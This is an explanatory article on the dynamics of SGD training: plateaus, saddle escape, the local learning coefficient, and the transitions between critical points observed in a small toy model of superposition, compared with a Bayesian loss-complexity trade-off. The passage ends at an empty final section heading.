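# Why SGD makes some transitions between critical points and not others

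## What is a transition between solution states, and when is it "permitted"?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the function's errors averaged over the data. In many networks, the loss stays nearly level for a long stretch of training, drops within a short one, and levels off again at a lower value. Each level stretch corresponds to a recognisable kind of solution, and each drop is a transition from one solution to another. Some pairs of solutions repeatedly appear as the two ends of a drop, while others never do, even where the second solution has the lower loss. Researchers have looked for the reason in statistics, the geometry of the loss, the symmetries of the network and the randomness of training.

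### The loss landscape and its plateaus

For fixed data, the loss is a function L(w) of the parameters w. With two parameters, we can picture it as a landscape where position represents the parameters and height represents the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the steps become a continuous motion called gradient flow, with dw/dt = −∇L(w). Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data. The estimate is right on average but noisy, so SGD sometimes moves uphill, which gradient flow never does.

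A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be a minimum, where no nearby setting has lower loss, or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In neural networks, critical points tend to form connected curves or surfaces of equal loss, because many parameter settings produce the same function.

Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, work through an example small enough to draw. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the product should equal some positive number σ. The loss is

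L(w₁, w₂) = ½(σ − w₁w₂)².

When σ = 1, the loss is zero along both branches of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle because the loss falls in both directions from it along w₁ = w₂ and rises in both directions along w₁ = −w₂.

The gradient flow is dw₁/dt = w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(1 − w₁w₂). Adding the two equations shows that w₁ + w₂ grows or shrinks in proportion to itself, so it can never change sign. The line w₁ = −w₂ therefore divides the plane into two basins of attraction. Starts with w₁ + w₂ > 0 end on the positive branch of the hyperbola, and starts with w₁ + w₂ < 0 end on the negative branch. A start on the line runs into the saddle and stays there, and *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that these are the only starts that don't reach either branch.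 The line is the saddle's stable manifold, the set of points that flow into it. The segment of the diagonal w₁ = w₂ between the two branches is its unstable manifold, the set of points that flow out of it. The flow also keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the starts that reach any single point on a branch all lie on one curve, which has no area. It therefore makes more sense to speak of the basin of a whole connected set of minima.

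A plateau arises because the speed of the flow equals the size of the gradient, which is zero at a critical point and small close to it. Suppose training starts on the diagonal at w₁ = w₂ = 0.01. The common value w obeys dw/dt = w(1 − w²) and at first grows like 0.01·eᵗ. The loss takes about 3.1 units of time to fall to nine tenths of its initial value, then only 1.8 more to fall to one tenth. If training starts at 0.0001 instead, the wait lengthens to about 7.8 units, but the drop still takes 1.8. The wait grows logarithmically as the starting distance from the saddle shrinks. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) gives the same logarithmic delay for a class of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

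With more than one saddle, the pattern can repeat. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) illustrates this with gradient flow on a two-dimensional loss. From a very small initialization, the flow jumps from the origin to one saddle, then to another, then to the global minimum, and hardly moves between jumps. It is uncertain how general this is. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, conjecture that small nonlinear networks typically pass several saddles before they settle in a minimum. They support the claim about saddles with simulations, while their theorem concerns the final minimum.

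### Moving through the landscape and adding data

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines the drop between two plateaus as a dynamical transition. A training run makes a dynamical transition from critical point α to critical point β if it is near α at one time, is near β at a later time, and encounters no other critical point in between. In the two-weight network, a run that begins near the origin makes a dynamical transition from the saddle to one of the valley floors.

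The definition applies to a single run and doesn't specify how close counts as "near". In practice, the evidence that a run has visited a critical point is a visible plateau in its loss curve. A visit too short to flatten the curve would go unnoticed, and the transitions before and after it would be counted as one.

Despite the shared vocabulary, a Bayesian phase transition is a different kind of change. As Chen and colleagues use the term, it occurs at the sample size where one region of parameter space overtakes another in posterior probability. The posterior is a probability distribution over all parameter settings, with density proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where n is the number of data points, Lₙ is the average loss on them, and φ is the prior density, assigned before seeing any data. Lower loss and larger volume both raise a region's posterior probability. Suppose region A has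 100 times the volume of region B, but its loss is 0.01 higher throughout. If the prior density is the same in both, the ratio of A's posterior probability to B's is 100·exp(−0.01n). A is about 37 times as probable as B at n = 100, and B is about 220 times as probable as A at n = 1,000. The transition from A to B takes place at n ≈ 460, where the two are equally probable.

A Bayesian transition from A to B is a change between separate posterior distributions, one for each number of data points n, rather than a movement over time. If a ridge surrounds region A, gradient flow that starts inside A stays there however many data points go into the loss, provided the ridge persists. The barrier is the height of this ridge, or strictly the smallest rise in loss that any path out of A must include. It doesn't affect which region holds more posterior probability. Chen and colleagues accordingly state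 that Bayesian and dynamical transitions have no necessary relation, and that a Bayesian transition might have no dynamical counterpart because of distance or high barriers.

Theorems about the posterior matter here partly because people use them to predict training. They do so in part because exact Bayesian inference requires too much computation for large networks and, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes, SGD takes its place in practice. For instance, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a posterior and uses it to predict the order in which SGD finds solutions. Beyond the theorem, that prediction depends on an assumption about how SGD behaves, which experiments have to test.

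### Measuring how much room a solution has

In the example of regions A and B, the volumes were fixed. Around a real critical point, the volume of parameters whose loss is within a given tolerance of the loss at that point shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the rate of shrinking matters more than the volume at any one tolerance. The local learning coefficient λ measures this rate. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

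Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as follows. Let w* be a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters around w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m a positive whole number. In the simplest cases m = 1, the logarithm disappears, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

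With one parameter and loss L(w) = w², the loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If L(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval around the flatter minimum is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε falls. Adding a second parameter that ranges from −1 to 1 and has no effect on the loss doubles both volumes at every ε. The exponents don't change, so a flat direction contributes 0 to λ.

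An ordinary bowl w₁² + w₂² has a disc of area πε below the tolerance, which gives λ = 1. Each point on the valley floor of the two-weight network has one steep direction and one flat one, which gives λ = 1/2. In general, a minimum that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2, and degenerate minima can have less (Hitchcock and Hoogland 2025, *From Global to Local*). The strength of the curvature affects only the constant c. For 100w² the interval is a tenth as long as for w², but λ is 1/2 for both, so λ does not measure sharpness in the usual sense. Counting the directions in which the loss curves does not always give λ either. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introduction to the theory that uses an older name for λ, gives an example of a minimum with no curvature in any direction, where the count would be zero although the loss changes around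 it.

Low λ therefore means a more degenerate solution, which researchers in this field also call simpler. Lau and colleagues explain that specifying the parameters takes about λ more bits each time an already small tolerance ε is halved, so a solution with low λ needs less precision.

The definition of λ assumes a minimum, but many plateaus in training lie at saddles. Close to the origin of the two-weight network, half of the surrounding parameters have a lower loss than the saddle, so V(ε) does not shrink to zero as ε does. Chen and colleagues tie λ to a region of parameter space in which the critical point has the lowest loss, but whether a given plateau has such a region must be checked case by case. Even where λ is well defined, it describes only the surroundings of one critical point and gives no information about the landscape between two.

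### Three meanings of "permitted"

Writers who say that a transition is not permitted, or that SGD does not make it, may mean that no path exists, that few runs take it, or that it takes too long. We can separate these meanings with a slightly larger example, which combines two of the two-weight networks, one with target σ = 2 and one with target σ = 1, and adds their losses. The combined system has four kinds of critical point. The loss is 2.5 when neither target is learned, 2 when only σ = 1 is learned, 0.5 when only σ = 2 is learned, and 0 when both are learned.

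A noise-free path from α to β is a gradient-flow trajectory that leaves α and arrives at β. The loss must be lower at β, but a lower loss does not guarantee that a path exists. For example, going from "only 1 learned" to "only 2 learned" would lower the total loss from 2 to 0.5, but there is no path between them. The two networks do not interact, so gradient flow can never raise the loss of either one, and the network with target 1 would have to unlearn it. Wendin and Altafini find a related pattern in larger linear networks. They construct a path of steadily falling loss from one critical point to another when everything learned at the first is also learned at the second, along with something more. When something is learned at each point that is not learned at the other, the loss along comparable paths often rises and falls.

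By contrast, noise-free paths lead from "neither learned" to each of the half-learned states, and the starting values determine which one training approaches first. A network with target σ that starts at a small value a leaves the saddle after a time of roughly ln(1/a)/σ. If both networks start at the same small value, the one with target 2 learns first, so the loss goes from 2.5 to 0.5 to 0 and training skips the critical point with loss 2. The network with target 1 learns first only if its initial value exceeds roughly the square root of the other's, for example about 0.01 when the other starts at 0.0001. This seldom happens when both values are random and on the same small scale.

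"Typical" always refers to a distribution of starting points, which the experimenter chooses. For example, a two-weight network that starts at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 goes straight to the valley floor without passing near the saddle. According to a well-known theorem, gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle with a direction of downward curvature, but a run can still spend most of its time near one.

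A transition may also take too long to happen during training. If we add a third weight, so that the loss becomes ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)², and start all three at 0.01, the wait near the origin rises to nearly 100 units. Starting from 0.0001, it rises to nearly 10,000, compared with less than 8 for two weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove the same scaling for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at scale one, the time to leave the first saddle does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like ε^−(r−2) for r of three or more. They point out that the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned when the computing budget runs out. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, show that the delay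 can be exponential even for fairly natural functions and random starts, whereas gradient descent with small random perturbations needs only polynomial time. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, obtains an exponential delay with just two variables.

The distinction affects how we interpret a transition that is never observed. Chen and colleagues write that one transition missing from their training runs "may occur, just with low probability per SGD step". This claim is about how long the transition might take to occur, and it could be true even if no noise-free path exists.

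The proposed explanations divide along the same lines. Symmetry and architecture can confine a trajectory to part of parameter space, and so determine whether a path exists. The geometry of the gradient flow determines this where architecture does not, and the shapes of the basins determine how many starting points take each path. The trade-off between loss and complexity concerns volumes in parameter space. It can help identify which solutions are typical if SGD favours regions roughly as the posterior does, but it cannot show that a path exists. Minibatch noise mainly affects how long a transition takes. It can shorten the time spent at a saddle, and given long enough, it may carry a run over a barrier that gradient flow would never cross.

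## What was observed in the toy model of superposition?

The puzzle of the missing transitions arose in the toy model of superposition, which researchers introduced in 2022 to study superposition, the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. Chen and colleagues took a version with six inputs, two hidden dimensions and only eighteen parameters, worked out its loss exactly, and compared the critical points they found with the plateaus in SGD training.

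### The network and its data

The network is an autoencoder, which means that its target output is its own input. It compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs six numbers from the two:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, Wᵀ is its transpose, and b is a list of six biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Each column Wᵢ has two entries, so we can draw W as six arrows from the origin of a plane. A unit is an output together with its arrow and bias.

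Every example in the data has at most one non-zero entry. Its position is one of the six, chosen with equal probability, and its value μ is uniformly random between 0 and 1. When input i has the value μ, the hidden layer holds μWᵢ, and unit j outputs

ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ).

Ideally, unit i outputs μ and the other five output zero. The loss is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over the data.

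Six arrows have to share a plane. Suppose that all arrows have length 1 and all biases are zero. Unit i then reproduces its input exactly, while unit j receives μ times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If the angle is at least 90°, this value is zero or negative, and ReLU outputs zero. If the angle is smaller, the value is positive, and unit j outputs something when it should output nothing. At most four arrows fit into a plane with every pair at least 90° apart, so the network can reconstruct four inputs perfectly. It must either leave out the other two or represent them with some interference.

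Each input that the network ignores adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss. If a unit always outputs zero, its squared error is μ² when its own input is active. This error averages 1/3, and the input is active in one example out of six. A network that outputs zero for everything therefore has a loss of 6/18. Chen and colleagues write the general formula as L = H/18, where H is a sum of one term per unit, so H is the loss expressed as a multiple of the amount one ignored input adds.

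### Eighteen families of critical points

Chen and colleagues call the known critical points of this loss k-gons. In a k-gon, k of the six arrows have equal length and equal spacing, so their tips form the corners of a regular polygon. (Some 4-gons are exceptions, as explained below.) The remaining arrows normally have length zero.

The standard 4-gon has four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero bias. The network reconstructs four inputs perfectly and ignores two, which gives H = 2.

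The 5-gon has five arrows of length 1.170, 72 degrees apart, each with a bias of −0.282. When one input is active, the two neighbouring units receive 0.423μ, and the bias keeps their output at zero until μ exceeds about two thirds. The bias also keeps the correct unit at zero when μ is below about 0.21. At higher values, the longer arrows partly offset the bias. The errors on the five represented inputs contribute 0.237 to H, and the ignored sixth input brings the total to 1.237, well below the 4-gon's 2. The 6-gon represents all six inputs, with arrows of length 1.321 and biases of −0.618, and has H = 0.867.

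Two further numbers describe the other units. The first, σ, counts the units that have an arrow of length zero and a positive bias. Such a unit outputs the same number on every example. The best constant is the average value of its input, 1/12, since the input is active in a sixth of the examples and averages 1/2 when active. Chen and colleagues write a plus sign for each of these units, so a 4(+) is a 4-gon in which one of the two spare units has a bias of 1/12 and the other has a negative bias.

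The second number, φ, occurs only with 4-gons and counts dead corners. A dead corner's unit always outputs zero because its bias is too negative for even its own input at full strength to overcome. The label has a minus sign for each dead corner, so 4(++−) describes a network with three working corners, one dead corner, and two spare units that output a constant 1/12. Spare units with a negative bias are also dead, but they get no sign.

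With six units, a 4-gon has two spare units and four corners, so σ can be 0, 1 or 2 and φ can be any integer from 0 to 4. That makes fifteen families of 4-gons. The 5-gon, the 5(+) and the 6-gon bring the total to eighteen families.

Each family contains infinitely many parameter settings. Rotating all the arrows together or renumbering the units leaves the loss unchanged. The biases of dead units can also take a wide range of negative values without affecting any output. In a 4(−−) with two neighbouring dead corners, a quarter of the plane contains no working arrow, and the two spare arrows can take non-zero lengths there, within limits set by the biases. A drawing of such a network may not resemble a square, although it has the same loss as the regular version.

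The working corners of the 4-gons have zero bias and stand at right angles, so their units are exactly at the point where ReLU switches on. If two neighbouring arrows move slightly closer together, each unit begins to respond to the other's input and the loss rises with the square of the overlap. If the arrows move apart, that error stays at zero. The gradient vanishes at the 4-gon either way, but the curvature depends on the direction of approach. The usual test for telling a saddle from a minimum therefore doesn't apply, because it uses a single matrix of second derivatives.

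Chen and colleagues prove that all these families are critical points, but they do not claim to have found every critical point of the loss. So any statement that training skipped no levels, or only one, applies only to the known critical points.

### The loss at each level

The losses of all fifteen 4-gons follow from a short count. The two spare inputs contribute 2 to H, and each dead corner contributes another 1. A spare unit with a bias of 1/12 does slightly better than a dead one. Its contribution to H as a function of its bias b is

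1 − 3b + 18b²,

where the middle term comes from the examples in which its input is active and the last from its constant output on all examples. The minimum lies at b = 1/12, where the value is 7/8. Each plus sign therefore saves 1/8, and the loss of a 4-gon is

L = (2 + φ − σ/8)/18.

| Dead corners (φ) | No plus sign | One plus sign | Two plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
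| 1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.319 |

The formula gives 0.10417 for the 4(+), the value that Chen and colleagues use in their calculations. The same calculation with five inputs instead of six gives 0.05667 for the 4(+), which also matches their figure. The 5-gon at 0.069, the 5(+) at 0.062 and the 6-gon at 0.048 lie below the fifteen 4-gons.

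The levels form groups of three. Within a group they are only 1/144 (about 0.007) apart, whereas reviving a dead corner lowers the loss by 1/18, eight times as much. The small gaps make it hard to identify a critical point from the height of a plateau alone. For a network at the standard 4-gon, the average loss on 1,000 random examples has a standard error of about 0.007, as large as the gap between the 4-gon and the 4(+). Chen and colleagues could tell the critical points apart because they also computed the exact loss from the weights and plotted the arrows and biases at each plateau.

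### Two sets of training runs

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples and started SGD at a 4-gon plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They used batches of 20 examples and a learning rate of 0.005, and trained for 4,500 epochs, or passes through the data, which is 225,000 steps. They chose this starting point so that runs would soon pass critical points with high loss, which makes transitions easier to observe. People do not usually initialize networks this way.

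About three quarters of the runs from 30 random seeds made no transition in 4,500 epochs. An appendix plots seven runs and describes them as all the runs from those seeds that had a transition. The paper's main example is an eighth run, so the count is eight if that run came from the same 30 seeds.

The second experiment used 400 runs with more varied starting points, which Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior for 100 data points. That posterior is still spread over many kinds of solution. Each run trained on 1,000 examples for 5,000 epochs. The loss curves concentrate in horizontal bands at the losses of the known critical points. This is better evidence than the first experiment that the catalogue covers the places where SGD slows down, because these runs did not all start next to a 4-gon. However, the posterior puts more weight on regions around low-loss critical points,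 so these starting points were not neutral either.

From the two experiments, Chen and colleagues report the following chains of transitions:

- 4(++−−−) to 4(+−−) to 4(−)
- 4(+−−−) to 4(−−)
- 4(++−−) to 4(+−) to 4
- 4(++−) to 4(+) to 5 to 5(+)

Some copies of the list give the first label as 4(++−−), which is missing a minus sign. The chain can't start there, because 4(++−−) has a loss of 0.208 and the loss would have to rise to reach 4(+−−) at 0.215. With three minus signs, the chain starts at 0.264 and the loss falls at every step. Chen and colleagues also use three minus signs when they discuss the run in their appendix and when they consider whether the transition has a counterpart in the posterior.

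The list gives no frequencies, but we can count the transitions in the eight plotted runs. Four of these runs went from the 4(+) to the 5-gon, one of them after an earlier plateau at the 4(++−). Two went from the 4(+−) to the 4-gon. Five other transitions on the list appear in one plotted run each, and the last, from the 5-gon to the 5(+), appears in none. It may come from the second experiment. There is therefore little evidence for most of the transitions, although whenever more than one run left the same critical point, they all went to the same next one.

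Chen and colleagues also estimated the local learning coefficient λ during training and found that the estimate rose with every drop in the loss. This led them to propose that transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts, a hypothesis about the trade-off between loss and complexity.

### Which levels training passed over

Some runs that left a critical point skipped the one with the next lower loss. The 4(++−), with a loss of 0.153, led to the 4(+) at 0.104 rather than the 4-gon at 0.111. The four runs that left the 4(+) all went to the 5-gon at 0.069, although the next known level below the 4(+) is the 4(++) at 0.097.

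The same thing happens almost everywhere on the list, as we can check by comparing each transition with the levels calculated above.

| Transition | Loss before and after | Known level passed over | Plotted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(++−−−) to 4(+−−) | 0.264 to 0.215 | 4(−−) at 0.222 | 1 |
| 4(+−−) to 4(−) | 0.215 to 0.167 | 4(++−−) at 0.208 | 1 |
| 4(+−−−) to 4(−−) | 0.271 to 0.222 | 4(++−−−) at 0.264 | 1 |
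| 4(++−−) to 4(+−) | 0.208 to 0.160 | 4(−) at 0.167 | 1 |
| 4(+−) to 4 | 0.160 to 0.111 | 4(++−) at 0.153 | 2 |
| 4(++−) to 4(+) | 0.153 to 0.104 | 4 at 0.111 | 1 |
| 4(+) to 5 | 0.104 to 0.069 | 4(++) at 0.097 | 4 |
| 5 to 5(+) | 0.069 to 0.062 | none | 0 |

Seven of the eight transitions pass over exactly one known level, meaning that the loss takes that level's value on the way down. The parameters need not come near the corresponding critical point, though in some cases it is not far away. For example, the 4-gon and the 4(+) differ only in the bias of one spare unit, which is negative in the 4-gon and 1/12 in the 4(+). A run that arrives at the 4(+) has therefore ended up close to a standard 4-gon without settling there.

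The eighteen levels are all different, so in 153 pairs the second critical point has a lower loss than the first, but the list contains only eight of these pairs. We can learn little from most of the missing pairs, because few or no runs were ever in a position to make the transition. The cases that need explaining are those in which a run left a critical point and went past a nearby level to a lower one.

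### A regularity in the list

The list published by Chen and colleagues has a pattern that they do not state as a rule. The following account is a descriptive reading of that list, not a result.

Every transition from one 4-gon to another removes one plus sign and one minus sign together. Removing a minus sign lowers H by 1 and removing a plus sign raises it by 1/8, so by the loss formula the loss falls by 7/144, or about 0.049, each time. No transition on the list only removes a minus sign from a 4-gon or only adds a plus sign to one, although either change would lower the loss, and removing only a minus sign would lower it by more than the observed transitions do.

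The chains also stop when no plus signs are left. The first ends at the 4(−), the second at the 4(−−) and the third at the standard 4-gon. The 4(+) still has a plus sign, which disappears when the fifth corner forms.

We can express both observations as a single count, the number of live units, where a unit is live if it produces an output on at least some examples. The live units are the working corners and the spare units with positive bias. The 4(++−) has three working corners and two such spare units, so it has five live units. The 4(+) has four and one, and the 5-gon has five and none, so each also has five live units. The first chain has three live units throughout, the second has two, and the third has four. In each of these transitions, one fewer unit outputs a constant and one more serves as a working corner. The seven levels passed over all belong to critical points with one more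 or one fewer live unit than the run had at its two plateaus.

The labels do not identify individual units, so a minus sign can disappear without the dead unit at that corner becoming active again. A live spare unit may have taken over the vacant corner, leaving the dead unit as an unmarked spare. This interpretation is more natural because a unit that outputs zero on every example receives no gradient.

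The transition from the 5-gon to the 5(+) does not fit the pattern. The 5-gon has five live units and the 5(+) has six, so a dead unit would have to acquire a positive bias. This transition also has the smallest drop on the list, at 0.007, and is the only one without a plotted run. We cannot tell from the published plots whether it is a true exception or whether the sixth unit in those runs was not yet completely dead when the loss levelled off near the 5-gon.

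### The 6-gon and the limits of the evidence

The 6-gon is the most conspicuous absence from the list. Its loss of 0.048 is the lowest of the known critical points, and researchers take it to be the global minimum. Chen and colleagues did not observe a transition to it from the 5-gon during training, even though their posterior shifts from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as the number of data points grows. By the count above, the standard 5-gon has one live unit too few to become a 6-gon. A transition to the 6-gon from the 5(+), which has six live units, would fit the pattern, but it isn't on the list either. No listed chain starts with six live units, so the list is little evidence of what such a run would do.

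A separate project by Neubauer and Assis provides some evidence on this point. They reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues, then trained networks of the same size on data with varying sparsity, where a sparsity of 1 means that only one input is active at a time. For each of ten sparsity levels, they did 200 runs with different seeds, each starting from a randomly perturbed 4-gon and lasting 20,000 epochs. They used all 1,024 training examples at every step, so there was no minibatch noise. They also added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

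At sparsities from 0.964 to 1, the best solutions are hexagons, but runs that started from a 4-gon rarely reached them. Many of these runs ended with one or more dead units, which Neubauer and Assis consider the main reason for their higher loss. Units that started with a small arrow and a large negative bias generally stayed dead throughout training. At a sparsity of 0.993, the run with the highest loss stayed at a 4-gon, and the run with the lowest loss reached a pentagon with its sixth arrow near zero.

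These results don't directly replicate the list of transitions because the inputs differ. An active input is always 1 in this project, but varies between 0 and 1 in the data of Chen and colleagues. This changes which hexagon is best. When one input is active at a time, a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 reproduces an input of 1 exactly and outputs zero for the others, so it has zero loss. On Chen and colleagues' data, the same hexagon has a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for their 6-gon. Dead units tend to stay dead under both kinds of data, but the loss levels differ.

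The published evidence concerns one very small network. Chen and colleagues could calculate the levels and recognise the plateaus because the network was so small, and researchers have no comparable catalogue for a large model. The list also depends on the chosen starting points and the learning rate. A run that starts with two dead units and keeps them will never become a 6-gon, whatever the 6-gon's loss, but another way of initializing the network could make 6-gons common. After a few additional runs, Neubauer reported that hexagons would have appeared more often with a step size of 0.05, ten times the one used in the main experiments.

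## Can a trade-off between loss and complexity explain the pattern?

λ rises at every drop in the loss, much as posterior probability in Bayesian statistics shifts from simple solutions with high loss to more complex solutions with low loss as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues propose that the two are connected. For the Bayesian side, they give a formula whose numerical predictions they checked by sampling, but the connection to training is a conjecture.

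### When one region overtakes another

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of exp(−n·L(w)) over the region, weighted by the prior. Suppose that the lowest loss in the region is L, at a critical point with coefficient λ. Parameters whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n add almost nothing to the integral. The others occupy a volume roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, by the definition of λ, so the integral is approximately a constant times

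exp(−n·L) · n^(−λ).

The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of this quantity:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c.

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe proved the formula for large n. The term c includes all the terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the prior, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a constant.

To compare two regions A and B, let ΔL, Δλ and Δc be B's values minus A's. The regions are equally probable when

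n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0.

If B has the lower loss, it is the more probable region above this critical sample size. With Δc left out, the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL.

The left side is positive for any n above 1, so the equation can have a solution only if λ rises as the loss falls. If B had both lower loss and lower λ, it would be more probable than A at every sample size, and no switch would occur.

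The equation also restricts the order of transitions. In a plot of loss against λ, a transition from A to B is a line that falls to the right with slope ΔL/Δλ. A steeper line means an earlier transition, because loss falls more per unit of λ. If a transition from B to C follows, its line must be shallower than the line from A to B.

### The 5-gon and the 6-gon

Chen and colleagues could test the formula on the 5-gon and the 6-gon because they knew λ exactly for both. At the 5-gon, the parameters can move in four independent directions without changing the loss. One rotates all the arrows, and the other three change the dead sixth unit's arrow and bias. The remaining 14 of the 18 directions contribute 1/2 each, so λ = 7. At the 6-gon, only the rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 directions give λ = 8.5.

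The loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.04819, which gives ΔL = −0.02055. The constants come from the prior, a standard normal distribution that gives less weight to larger parameters. Chen and colleagues approximate c by half the sum of the squared parameters, about 3.62 for the 5-gon and 6.38 for the 6-gon. The equation is then

−0.02055·n + 1.5·log n + 2.75 = 0,

and its solution is n = 601. Without the constant it would be about 445, so the prior matters even at several hundred data points.

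They then sampled the posterior at a range of sample sizes n. For each n, they drew ten datasets and ran six random walks per dataset with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard algorithm for this. They sorted the sampled networks by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 data points, which is close agreement for a formula that is exact only in the limit of large n. In a version of the model with five inputs, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. The 4(+) has lower loss than the 4-gon but never held the largest share, as the formula predicts.

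For the transition from the 4(+) to the 5-gon, which four of the plotted training runs made, Chen and colleagues calculate a critical sample size of about 380. This figure is less certain because they only have an estimate of λ for the 4(+). They use Δλ = 2, which is close to the difference between their estimates for the two critical points. If we use the exact value of 7 for the 5-gon and their estimate of 5.76 for the 4(+), Δλ is 1.24 and the critical sample size falls to about 240. Both figures are below 400, where many samples were too far from the known critical points to be sorted reliably.

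### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjecture that if training makes a dynamical transition from α to β, the posterior also has a transition from α to β at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, where the Bayesian transition is the "antecedent" of the dynamical one.

The hypothesis requires only that β become more probable than α, and some third region may be more probable than both. The transition from the 5-gon to the 5(+) is an example. By the formula, the 5(+) overtakes the 5-gon at about 1,590 data points, long after the 6-gon has overtaken both.

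Chen and colleagues noted the rise in λ and also plotted the free energies, including the constants, of the two ends of each transition against n to see whether the curves cross. They conclude that six of the eight transitions probably have antecedents. The other two are 4(++−−−) to 4(+−−) and 4(+−−−) to 4(−−). In these cases the estimate of λ rises by only 0.20 and 0.07, while the estimates have standard deviations between 0.76 and 1.00. The formula would place the switches at roughly 23 and 14 data points, far too few for a large-n approximation.

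The chains also obey the rule about slopes. Every transition between two 4-gons lowers the loss by the same amount, so λ must rise by more each time to satisfy the rule. The estimate rises by 0.20 and then 0.90 in the first chain, and by 0.80 and then 1.90 in the third. In the last chain, the slope goes from −0.0292 to −0.0286 to −0.0046, though the first two slopes differ by far less than the uncertainty in λ.

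That uncertainty affects all the evidence involving 4-gons. The estimator samples parameters near a critical point, but near critical points with high loss the sampler often moved to regions of lower loss, which produced negative estimates during training. For their table of reference values, Chen and colleagues chose smaller steps and discarded runs in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. Even so, their estimate for the 5(+) is 9.9, while the exact value is 8.5. The 4-gons have another problem because the curvature of the loss there depends on direction. With only four inputs, the calculation for the standard 4-gon gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side one approaches from.

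### How much the condition rules out

Even if every observed transition has a Bayesian antecedent, this explains the pattern only if the missing transitions lack one. With the exact values of λ for the 5-gon, 5(+) and 6-gon and the published estimates for the rest, λ rises in 151 of the 153 pairs in which the second critical point has the lower loss. The exceptions are 4(++−−−) to 4(−−), where the estimate falls slightly, and 5(+) to 6, where λ stays the same. The trade-off therefore allows 151 transitions, so it can't explain why only eight appear on the list.

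The transition from the 4(+) to the 4(++) illustrates the problem. The loss falls slightly, and the estimate of λ rises from 5.76 to 6.20. By the formula, the switch comes at about 380 data points. Chen and colleagues give the same figure for the transition from the 4(+) to the 5-gon, but only the transition to the 5-gon is on the list.

A stronger hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues do not propose, is that training skips a level whenever the posterior would, meaning that at no sample size is the level more probable than both the start and the end of the transition. If we use the exact λ for the 5-gon, the 4(++) meets this condition, because it overtakes the 4(+) only at about 380 data points, when the 5-gon is already more probable than either. An extra plus sign reduces the loss by only 1/144 and raises λ by about half a unit, so it reduces the loss less per unit of λ than a fifth corner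 does.

The same idea fails for the transition from the 4(++−) to the 4(+), which skips the standard 4-gon. Between about 160 and 400 data points, the formula makes the 4-gon more probable than either of them. The stronger hypothesis accounts for four of the seven transitions that skipped a known level, and in each of these the skipped level has one more live unit than the run had. In the three it doesn't explain, the skipped level has one fewer. The estimates of λ are too rough to make this division certain, but they don't support the idea that the posterior's ranking alone determines which levels a run skips.

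Counting only the Bayesian transitions in which the largest share of the posterior moves from one region to another doesn't help either. On the same estimates, no critical point with a plus sign ever has the largest share. All eight transitions on the list start or end at such a point, so none would have a Bayesian antecedent. The hypothesis therefore has to use the weaker definition, in which one region only needs to overtake another, and under that definition it rules out very little.

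### Sample size is not training time

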